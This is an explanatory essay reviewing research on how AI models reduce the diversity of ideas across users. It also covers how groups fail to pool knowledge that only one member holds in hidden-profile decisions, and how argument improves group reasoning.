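One conversation with an AI model seems to produce about as wide a range of ideas as one person does, so it is a poor substitute for four colleagues. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for ten ideas in each of 99 separate sessions. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form the product took, using 28 categories in all. Within a list, people and GPT-4o reached new categories at almost the same rate, about one per idea.

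The difference appeared when the researchers pooled the lists. The 990 human ideas covered 208 combinations of fitness type, need and form, while GPT-4o's 990 ideas covered 89. Random groups of ten people covered 59 combinations on average, and groups of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 40. Someone who reads only their own session sees a list as varied as one a person would write and can't tell how much it overlaps with other users' lists.

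### Why different users get similar answers

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to how knowledge is spread across people. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, and a software engineer one that turns workouts into a game. Each knows a small, uneven part of what humanity knows, so they start from different places. A model's training text comes from millions of people, but pre-training merges it into a single set of probabilities, and every session draws on that set.

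Post-training can narrow the range further by rewarding the answers people like best. Suppose there are five reasonable routes into the Polish market, and managers thinking alone would choose them 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of the time. Two managers would pick the same route 22.5 percent of the time. Now suppose training has made a model suggest the most popular route 70 percent of the time, and the others 15, 10, 4 and 1 percent. Two managers who each took the model's suggestion would pick the same route 52 percent of the time. The model can still produce all five routes, but most users will never see the last two.

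Jiang and colleagues looked for a flaw in post-training that could have this effect. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers, in place of human raters. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores tracked the human average less closely among answers that people rated about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favor that answer. The evidence is weak because correlations usually fall when researchers compare only items of similar quality, and Jiang and colleagues did not train a model to see whether its answers became less varied.

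Newer models may narrow the pool further. Counting only the first idea from each person or session, Deng and colleagues found that ten people's ideas spanned about 14 categories, those from ten GPT-4o sessions about 9, and those from ten sessions with the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol 4.2. The lowest possible score is 3, when all ten ideas are of the same type, serve the same need and take the same form. Deng and colleagues suggest that post-training increasingly steers models toward a single preferred response, but they did not test this.

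### Measuring how alike ideas are

Most other studies measure diversity with embeddings instead of categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists, **a** and **b**, by their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

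Real embeddings often have 512 or 1,536 numbers. These invented ones have three:

| Plan for Poland | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A: sell through one national distributor | (2, 2, 1) |
| B: sell through several regional distributors | (2, 1, 2) |
| C: sell through a restaurant-supply wholesaler | (1, 2, 2) |
| D: rent machines directly to cafés | (−1, 2, 2) |

Each list has a length of 3. For A and B, the top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. The other pairs among A, B and C also score 0.89, so the pool's average is 0.89. If D replaces C, its similarity to A and to B is 4/9, or 0.44, and the average falls to 0.59, which indicates a more diverse pool.

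Embedding similarity scores can reflect wording rather than meaning. Deng and colleagues describe two people who both suggested eating more fruit, but in such different words that the similarity was only 0.37. Two of GPT-4o's ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71 because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and an app. In the same study, one embedding measure made the gap between people and GPT-4o look two to three times as large as the category measures did. Scores also depend on the embedding model and the task, so a 0.8 in one study cannot be compared with a 0.4 in another.

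### Overlap within and between models

Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations 50 times, then measured the cosine similarity of the answers. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Managers who each use a different chatbot may therefore get less variety than they expect.

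Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They examined pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same request. The models did repeat their ideas, but much less than the original comparison implied. Jiang and colleagues concede in the current version of their paper that the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

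In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, they described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90 percent used a river and about 3 percent used weaving, so there was one dominant idea and many rare ones. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a human group might also have repeated itself. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of those they received came from AI.

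*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models with people by giving the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Individually, the chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were significantly more alike than the people's. Together, this study and the fitness experiment are better evidence than the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar answers.

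### What people do with the suggestions

A user can ignore a model's suggestion or change it beyond recognition, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar work. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment on the effect of such suggestions. The researchers asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without help, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

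Stories from writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher on novelty and 9.0 percent higher on usefulness, defined as suitability for readers and potential as a published book. Nearly all the benefit went to less creative writers. The researchers had measured creativity beforehand by asking every writer for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas, the less creative writers' stories gained 10.7 percent in novelty and 11.5 percent in usefulness, which brought them level with those of the most creative writers.

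The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on that scale, but the scores of stories written without AI ideas spanned only about 8 points.

The likely cause is anchoring, in which people's later ideas stay close to an early suggestion. Writers with access to AI wrote stories that were about 5 percent more similar to an AI idea than unaided writers' stories were to an AI idea on the same topic. Letting one group request more ideas did little to prevent this, perhaps because its writers requested only 2.55 on average. The experiment offered story openings but no conversation, so it can't show whether a long exchange would bring in more of the writer's own ideas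 or more of the model's.

Wharton researchers Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found a similar pattern in 2025 when they reanalyzed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. Participants in the original experiments did everyday creative tasks with ChatGPT, with web search or with no help, and judges rated the ChatGPT answers more creative. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced those results from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. The gains in creativity were often large, ranging from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

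Meincke and his coauthors examined how much people's answers differed from each other. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 percent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". All the ideas from people without ChatGPT were unique. The toy task produced the most striking result, but 37 of 45 statistical comparisons across five experiments showed a significant drop in diversity. One experiment showed no clear drop, possibly because its task left little room for variety.

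The participants may have caused some of the overlap themselves. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that they often typed similar prompts, which is unsurprising given that they all had the same short task. Managers at different companies would describe different products, budgets and customers, so their answers should be more varied than the toy ideas in the experiment. Five colleagues who all paste in the same briefing document are more like the experiment's participants.

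### Better product ideas from a narrower range

Business ideas are a harder test than toys and stories, because a company wants to know whether anyone would buy the result. For *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) took 200 product ideas from MBA students in a 2021 course, before chatbots were common. The products had to sell to college students for $50 or less. The researchers then had GPT-4 produce 100 ideas from the instructions given to the students, and another 100 after also showing it six successful ideas from earlier classes.

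College-age Americans said how likely they would be to buy each product, and another panel rated how novel each one was. The researchers converted both sets of answers to percentages.

| Source | Ideas | Purchase intent | Novelty | Ideas in the top 40 | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 40.6% | 5 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4, instructions only | 100 | 46.4% | 36.7% | 15 | 0.41 |
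| GPT-4, with six examples | 100 | 49.3% | 36.1% | 20 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 and the students each contributed 200 ideas, and GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 with the highest purchase intent. Its writing style does not seem to explain this lead. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style, purchase intent rose by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

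GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike. To check whether style alone explained this, the researchers had a model reword all 400 ideas, and 80 to 90 percent of the gap in similarity remained. Deng and colleagues' warning about wording therefore matters less for this set of products.

The students' extra variety had limited commercial value. The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the lower its purchase intent tended to be. The students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median on both novelty and purchase intent. GPT-4 produced more appealing but familiar products, while the students produced more novel products that few people wanted. A survey may undervalue an unfamiliar product that buyers would come to like, but nothing in these ratings suggests that the students found a group of promising ideas that GPT-4 missed.

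Terwiesch and colleagues then measured diversity in five datasets, from their own study and three earlier ones. In all five, the AI ideas were more alike than the human ideas. The gap was smallest when people and GPT-3, an older model, listed uses for everyday objects, with an average similarity of 0.17 for people and 0.19 for GPT-3. It was among the largest for business problems related to reuse and recycling, where the human average was 0.25 and the AI averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, depending on the prompt.

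The advantage in quality is less consistent. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people and generative AI perform about equally on creative tasks on average, and that AI has a moderate advantage mainly when the model is GPT-4. Diversity shows no clear trend from older to newer models. Most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested while looking for remedies were more varied than GPT-4, though none matched the students. In the fitness experiment, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-4o.

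### The average effect across studies

The product study compared people against a model working alone, but more often a person works with AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) examined that situation in a meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, posted as a preprint in April. They combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant fall in diversity when people used AI.

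The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AI-assisted piece would be more similar to its peers than an unaided piece is to its own about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect. The gaps in Terwiesch and colleagues' five datasets ranged from 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. The two sets of figures come from different tasks and measures, but the difference suggests that when people add their own ideas, they restore some of the variety a model lacks.

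The average of 0.334 may understate the effect on work like the coffee-machine manager's. Diversity fell most when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and less in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Studies of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common also showed a small reduction. Dolan reports that the effect seemed to carry over into later tasks done without AI, but only a few studies had tested this.

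### When AI examples made ideas more varied

One large experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 volunteers from 48 countries for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, each volunteer ranked a set of example ideas by creativity. Some sets contained only human ideas, and others included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT.

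The human examples were ideas from earlier participants in the same condition, who were arranged in chains of 20. The experiment was therefore a little like a slow brainstorming session in which everyone reads the latest contributions before adding one.

People who saw many AI examples produced a more diverse pool of ideas than those who saw only human ones. The effect was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. Seeing only a few AI examples made little or no difference. The individual ideas were no more creative, as scored by a model trained on human ratings.

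Ideas in the chains without AI grew more alike as people read and echoed their predecessors. This convergence disappeared in chains with many AI examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas partly counteracted it by bringing in something from outside the chain.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' result can be true alongside the others because their experiment made a different comparison. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers without AI worked independently, like a nominal group. Each had their own starting point, and AI replaced many of those with suggestions from a single source. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, the participants without AI were already reading each other's ideas, so the AI examples added a new source to one they shared. The experiment had no condition without examples, so it cannot show whether AI ideas would have made a pool more varied than independent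 thinking does.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants also encountered the ideas differently from chatbot users. They ranked several ideas from different sources and then had to think of another, without talking to the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for a plan gets a direct answer to their own question and may simply develop it. If the five people in the coffee-machine meeting had been stuck on the distributor plan for half an hour, an AI suggestion on the whiteboard might have helped them think of something else. But all five might have arrived with the distributor plan if each had asked the same model before the meeting.

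### When lost diversity makes the best idea worse

A company that develops only its best idea may not mind a narrower pool if the ideas in it are better. A simple model shows how much better they have to be. Suppose a company collects n ideas whose quality follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the correlation in quality between any two ideas is ρ. The quality of idea i is then

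qᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ × z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × zᵢ)

where z₀ and all the zᵢ are independent draws from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term with z₀ is what the ideas have in common, such as their reliance on a local distributor. It raises or lowers every idea by the same amount, so choosing among them cannot improve it, and its average is zero. Only the zᵢ terms give the company something to choose between. If mₙ is the expected highest value of n independent standard draws, then

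expected best = μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × mₙ

For ten ideas, mₙ is 1.54. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the expected quality of the best idea from 1.54 standard deviations above the mean to 0.707 × 1.54, or 1.09. An AI model that caused this much correlation would have to raise average quality by 0.45 standard deviations for the company's best idea to be expected to be as good as before. The table shows the same calculation, in standard deviations, for other numbers of ideas.

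| Number of ideas | Expected best above the mean, ρ = 0 | Expected best above the mean, ρ = 0.5 | Rise in average quality needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 0.66 |

Someone who needs only one decent idea loses nothing when ideas resemble each other, so any rise in average quality is a gain. As the number of ideas grows, average quality must rise more to make up for lost diversity, so the loss hurts a company running a large idea contest the most.

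The product study roughly shows how large the rise can be. In that study, 17.5 percent of the AI ideas and 2.5 percent of the students' ideas reached the top tenth. If the quality of both sets follows bell curves of equal width, the average AI idea was about one standard deviation better. If each side produced ten ideas and the quality of the students' ideas was uncorrelated, the quality of the AI ideas would need a correlation of about 0.9 before the students could expect to have the best idea. With fifty ideas each, a correlation of about 0.7 would be enough.

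A similarity score doesn't measure ρ, because plans with similar wording can still differ widely in quality. In the formula, correlation is harmful because it reduces how much quality varies within the pool. Terwiesch and colleagues found that purchase intent varied about as much among the AI ideas as among the students', which suggests that similar wording did little harm in that case. However, some of that variation was noise, because only about 20 people rated each idea.

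The calculation also assumes that the company can recognize its best idea, which the groups in Girotra and colleagues' experiment mostly failed to do. A team with this problem gains little from a diverse pool until it gets better at choosing, and would benefit more from raising the average quality of its ideas.

### Who gains and who loses

The expected best doesn't account for the risk that all the ideas fail together. Suppose five companies each plan their entry into Poland, and an unaided plan has a 30 percent chance of working. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If all five companies instead use the same AI model, it might raise each plan's chance to 40 percent but make the plans so alike that they succeed or fail together. Each company is then more likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one does falls to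 40 percent. This is the extreme case, since real plans would never be perfectly correlated.

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. A manager who gave up AI to keep the market varied would have a worse plan and barely affect the variety. People whose unaided ideas were weakest gain the most from AI. Highly creative people gain little and may lose an advantage as everyone else's work improves.

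Much of the harm falls on customers, who have fewer kinds of product to choose from. Deng and colleagues note that later development can improve a company's ideas but cannot make up for the ones nobody had. They also cite an analysis by Hao and others of more than 41 million research papers, which found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive while the range of topics across science shrank.

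When a company's employees consult the same AI models, the company gets both the benefits and the narrower pool of ideas. Unlike five competing firms, it can ask some employees to start from something other than those models.

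## Knowledge that only one member of a group holds

A company can collect ideas from people who never meet, but some decisions require somebody to bring together facts scattered among colleagues. Psychologists call the hardest case a hidden profile, a decision whose best option becomes clear only when members combine facts that each of them holds alone.

Suppose three colleagues at the coffee-machine company have to choose between two ways to enter the Polish market. Option A is to rent machines directly to cafés, and option B is to sell through a national distributor. All three know B's three strengths: it is quick to start, costs little up front and comes with existing customers. A has six strengths, but each colleague knows only two of them.

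| Colleague | Strengths of A they know | Strengths of B they know |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | Two café chains have asked to rent; no competitor offers rentals | All three |
| Finance colleague | A bank has offered cheap financing; rental income would cover the slow summer | All three |
| Head of repairs | A repair crew near the border has spare time; returned machines are cheap to refurbish | All three |

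Each colleague knows two strengths of A and three of B, so if every strength counts equally, each prefers B. Together they know six strengths of A and the same three of B, so A is the better choice.

Suppose each colleague privately asks an accurate AI model, giving it only what they know. It recommends B to each of them. When the colleagues meet, they find that they all agree and that three separate consultations support B, so they choose it within five minutes. If one of them had given the model all three lists, it would have recommended A.

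The model reasoned correctly every time, but the group made the wrong choice because nobody pooled the facts. A more capable model given any one list would still favor B, although it might suggest checking with colleagues before deciding.

Pooling the recommendations would not help either. Adding up the three colleagues' scores gives B nine points and A six, because the total includes each of B's strengths three times. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes the same problem with three people judging a suspect. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one. Combining their votes produces a guilty verdict, even though the three exonerating facts outnumber the two incriminating ones.

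Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 AI models on 65 hidden profiles. When given only one member's facts, each model chose the right option between 8 and 22 percent of the time. When given all the facts, the models averaged 81 percent. The researchers had kept most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 did well on them with full information and badly without it, so the size of the gap partly reflects that selection.

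A fact may also matter only when combined with another. In one of these tasks, a group has to choose among three places to go in an emergency. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group has to combine the two facts to see that the bridge is unusable.

### What groups do with scattered facts

The three colleagues could avoid the mistake by telling each other what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups do this. Students read about three candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. Each of the three also had four bad points.

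In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83 percent of the groups chose A. In another 38 groups, the researchers divided some of the facts among the members. In one version, each member read only two of A's good points but all of its bad ones, and all of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. The members of each group together still had every fact, but only 18 percent of the 38 groups chose A.

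In that version, discussion seems to have reinforced the mistake. Support for B rose from 61 percent of members beforehand to 75 percent afterward, even though the researchers had warned everyone that others might have information they lacked. Across the whole experiment, 52 of the 56 groups chose the candidate who started with the most supporters, or one of two tied for the most. The seven groups with divided facts that chose A had all begun with at least two members who favored A.

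Stasser and Titus explain the result partly by how likely each fact is to come up. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that everybody knows has more chances to be mentioned. Suppose each of the three colleagues has a 40 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all three then comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, compared with 40 percent for a fact known to one. On average, 2.4 of A's six strengths and 2.4 of B's three come up, so A and B seem tied.

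People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. If this cuts the chance of mentioning a strength of A to 25 percent, an average of only 1.5 of A's strengths come up in the meeting. Each colleague then leaves knowing, on average, three strengths of A and three of B, and has no clear reason to switch.

Later research confirms that groups make poor use of knowledge that only one member holds. Jarrett (2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which found that groups spend most of their time discussing information their members already share. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all of them. Larger groups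 typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on shared information, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

The eightfold figure is probably a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 83 percent of fully informed groups choose correctly, dividing the odds by eight gives a success rate of 38 percent, while dividing the success rate itself by eight gives 10 percent. Recent experiments have found success rates of about a third, which is closer to the 38 percent.

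Offering a reward does not remove the problem. In the experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the worse option most of the time, even though their members had the same goals and a financial incentive to choose well.

In a large 2026 experiment, Córdova and colleagues asked groups of three to choose among candidates for a faculty job. Without help, 33 percent of groups agreed on the best candidate. On average, these groups mentioned only 1.7 of the six privately held facts about that candidate.

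Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Only 31 percent of unaided groups chose the best city, and in 61 percent of them at least one member contributed no new fact. Yet 60 percent would have chosen correctly if they had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, so many groups had enough evidence but didn't act on it. With an AI facilitator, groups shared more facts but didn't clearly make better decisions.

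Getting people to speak therefore solves only part of the problem. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants studied their own partial facts and then, instead of holding a discussion, read a record of one in which the members had exchanged everything. Most of those whose own facts had favored a wrong option still missed the right one. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, conclude that groups exchange too little information overall, and that their preference for facts everyone already knows is not the main obstacle. They add that some groups fail even when the discussion goes well.

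This is a problem for anyone who develops a plan with a chatbot before consulting colleagues. By the time the head of repairs mentions the warehouse, the manager already has a preferred plan and may treat the news as a detail to work around. *Listen First, Comment Later*, in strategy+business, summarizes research in which groups made better decisions when they shared new information at the start of a meeting and saved opinions for the end. This suggests that someone who has consulted an AI model should start with the facts they gave it and share its recommendation later.

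### When members disagree beforehand

A group whose members arrive with different preferences has more reason to compare facts. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, where they asked 135 groups of three students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But in the groups with a hidden profile, each member saw only three of the best candidate's good points and all three bad ones, and saw all four good points and only two bad ones for each of the others.

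The students first chose a candidate privately. The researchers then used those choices to put together groups that agreed or disagreed.

| Members before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred the best one | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred the best one | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

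Disagreement helped even when everybody was wrong. On average, groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. The members of one group that agreed found that their preferences matched and finished without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

The rise from 7 to 26 percent is barely statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random because they needed members with particular preferences. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit. In their second version of the divided facts, some members had reason to favor B and others C, and 12 percent of those groups chose A, compared with 24 percent when the facts favored B for everyone. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed groups based on people's actual choices because, they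 point out, giving people different facts doesn't reliably make them disagree.

Private AI advice could remove useful disagreement. People weigh the same facts differently, so a few reach the right answer even when the information is misleading. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the pilot task on individuals who had only some of the facts, 11 percent picked the best candidate. Li and colleagues gave three of their tasks to people and GPT-4.1. With only some of the facts, people were right 12.5 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 0.8 percent.

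If four people choose independently, each with a 12.5 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one starts with the right answer is 1 − 0.875⁴, or 41 percent. If each instead adopted GPT-4.1's answer from a separate conversation, that chance would be about 3 percent. The model follows the evidence it has more consistently than people do, so here the group would be less likely to have a member who might argue for the best option. The calculation rests on one older model and three tasks, and nobody in the experiment took advice from an AI, so it shows only how the harm could arise.

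### How much a meeting helps

These experiments weaken the argument that colleagues pool what they know in meetings. In a hidden profile, the members together have all the information they need, but the group usually still chooses wrongly. A manager who skips such a meeting to consult a chatbot gives up perhaps a one-in-three chance of getting the right answer.

That chance is still better than the one the manager has alone. In Li and colleagues' human groups, accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent afterward, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4 percent. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap. Someone who consults an AI model with only their own facts cannot close any of it, however long the conversation lasts.

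The researchers also put groups at a disadvantage by arranging the facts so that common knowledge was misleading. Stasser and Titus note that when each member's facts are a representative sample of the whole, everybody already prefers the best option and discussion only confirms it. Nobody knows how often real decisions contain a hidden profile. In many real decisions, a manager with a chatbot and a decent share of the facts would do fine without a group.

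Colleagues should also have some advantages over the participants, who were often strangers working from facts they had just read. The head of repairs has been dealing with the full warehouse for weeks, and everybody knows whom to ask about spare parts. But colleagues also have bosses to please and budgets to protect, and no experimenter reminds them that others in the group may know something they don't.

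### Whether a company-wide assistant could pool the facts

An assistant with access to everyone's documents could, in principle, combine the three colleagues' lists without a meeting. It might also use the information better than they would. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to both people and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 73 percent of the time with all the facts, compared with 60 percent for people. The hidden profile would disappear if all three colleagues had written down what they knew and the assistant had found and read it.

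The assistant still could not find unrecorded facts, such as the state of the warehouse. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) points out that, in software work, information an AI tool cannot reach has no effect on its results. AI tools may, however, capture some of this knowledge from private conversations and share it. *Hivemind* (2026), which is unrelated to *Artificial Hivemind*, proposes a system in which employees' AI assistants remember the decisions, reasons and past failures that come up in conversation, and answer questions from other people's assistants. If the head of repairs had complained to an assistant about the warehouse in November, the manager's assistant could have found out in December. But *Hivemind* claims to capture only traces of what people know from their own work and exchanges with others. The system would miss physical skills, knowledge that an organization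 holds collectively, and anything that people never mention to an assistant.

Even when the facts are on file, an assistant may not know which ones the company relies on. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested twelve AI agents on questions about a company's records. One question involved conflicting amounts, and a field in the records named the system to trust. Claude Fable 5.1 found that field in every run. For two other questions, the agents had to notice something that no record pointed out, such as that only one of several proposals had a price guarantee covering the signing date. The twelve agents answered these two correctly once in 72 attempts. The strongest agents searched less on them than on any other question and never declined to answer, which suggests that they found a plausible figure and stopped.

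*Era by Eon* describes the missing knowledge as small, and writing it down would make it available. But someone has to realize a fact is worth recording before anyone needs it. The head of repairs might see no reason to write a note about warehouse space, since everyone in repairs can see the boxes.

Other facts, such as pay, legal disputes, planned layoffs and acquisition talks, are written down, but only some people may read them. If the assistant uses only the files each person may open, three colleagues who ask it the same question may get answers based on different facts, which recreates the hidden profile. If it draws on every file, its advice alone can reveal a secret. A manager who is told without explanation that a ten-year lease in Gdańsk is unwise may guess that the company plans to leave the city. A colleague who knows the secret can sometimes suggest waiting a month without saying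 why, although many would keep quiet.

Facts that nobody thinks to ask about are the hardest to reach. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an AI coding agent whose task depended on two unwritten agreements about how parts of a program worked together. The agent never looked for them, showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and confidently submitted well-organized code that failed every test. The coffee-machine manager likewise has no reason to ask about the warehouse. The manager could ask the assistant to look for anything in the company that might delay a January launch, and the assistant might then find a recorded problem.

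## How argument and dissent improve group decisions

Colleagues who know the same facts can still improve a plan by disagreeing about what follows from them. Suppose the coffee-machine manager and the finance colleague both know that a Polish distributor would keep 30 percent of the sale price. The manager thinks this is reasonable for a quick start, and the finance colleague thinks the company would lose money on every machine. To settle this, they have to work through the figures, which neither had much reason to do while everybody agreed.

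In experiments, groups that argue about a puzzle solve it far more often than individuals do, as long as someone can show why the answer is right. The benefit is less certain for questions of judgment, and workplace teams that report more disagreement do not perform better on average.

### Why people reason better with an opponent

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their attempts at persuasion. Persuading someone requires reasons for only one side, so people easily find reasons for their own view and seldom look for reasons against it. Listeners need to avoid being misled, so people examine others' arguments more strictly than their own.

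In some studies that Mercier and Sperber review, participants thought for a few minutes about a question such as what causes school failure, then defended their view to a researcher. Their arguments were often shallow and generally failed to anticipate objections. Yet when mock jurors who had reached a verdict heard a different one, nearly all could argue against it. People seem able to find counterarguments, but they do so mostly for claims they don't hold.

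People are also fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones when the outcome matters to them. In a 1979 experiment, students heard arguments for a new compulsory exam. Those who would have had to take it were much more influenced by strong arguments, such as data on graduate admissions, than by weak ones.

If this account is right, a manager who picks the distributor plan and then thinks about it alone for another hour will mostly come up with more reasons for it. The same habit does less harm in a meeting where people disagree. The manager argues for a distributor, the engineer argues for renting to cafés, and each looks for flaws in the other's argument, so both options get a proper test even if neither person is impartial.

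Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replied that even if reasoning began as argument, people came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences. The evolutionary claim is hard to test, but the advice to seek out disagreement depends instead on whether discussion improves people's reasoning. Much of the evidence on that question comes from a puzzle with four cards.

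### The card selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the card selection task in the 1960s. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. They choose which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Most people choose A and 4, the cards that match the words "vowel" and "even" in the rule. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule.

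| Card | Turn it over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | An odd number on the back would break the rule |
| K | No | The rule says nothing about consonants |
| 4 | No | The rule holds whether the back shows a vowel or a consonant |
| 7 | Yes | A vowel on the back would break the rule |

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to American undergraduates in 1998. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports that about 9 percent solved it alone, compared with 70 percent of those who discussed it in groups. Mercier and Sperber give a figure of 80 percent, the result for groups whose members had first tried the task alone. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9 to 50 percent in one and 20 to 63 percent in another.

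Extra motivation is an unlikely explanation, because offering people money for the right answer generally does not help them solve the task. Groups also don't seem to defer to whoever looks cleverest, since transcripts show that most people gave up their first answer only after someone had convinced them it was wrong. Members don't even need to cooperate. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, people who competed in auctions learned as much about the task as people in ordinary discussion groups.

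The largest collection of such discussions, *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021), has more modest results. It covers 500 groups of two to five people, nearly all recruited online. Each person answered alone, discussed the task with the others by text chat for a few minutes, and then answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 11 to 33 percent.

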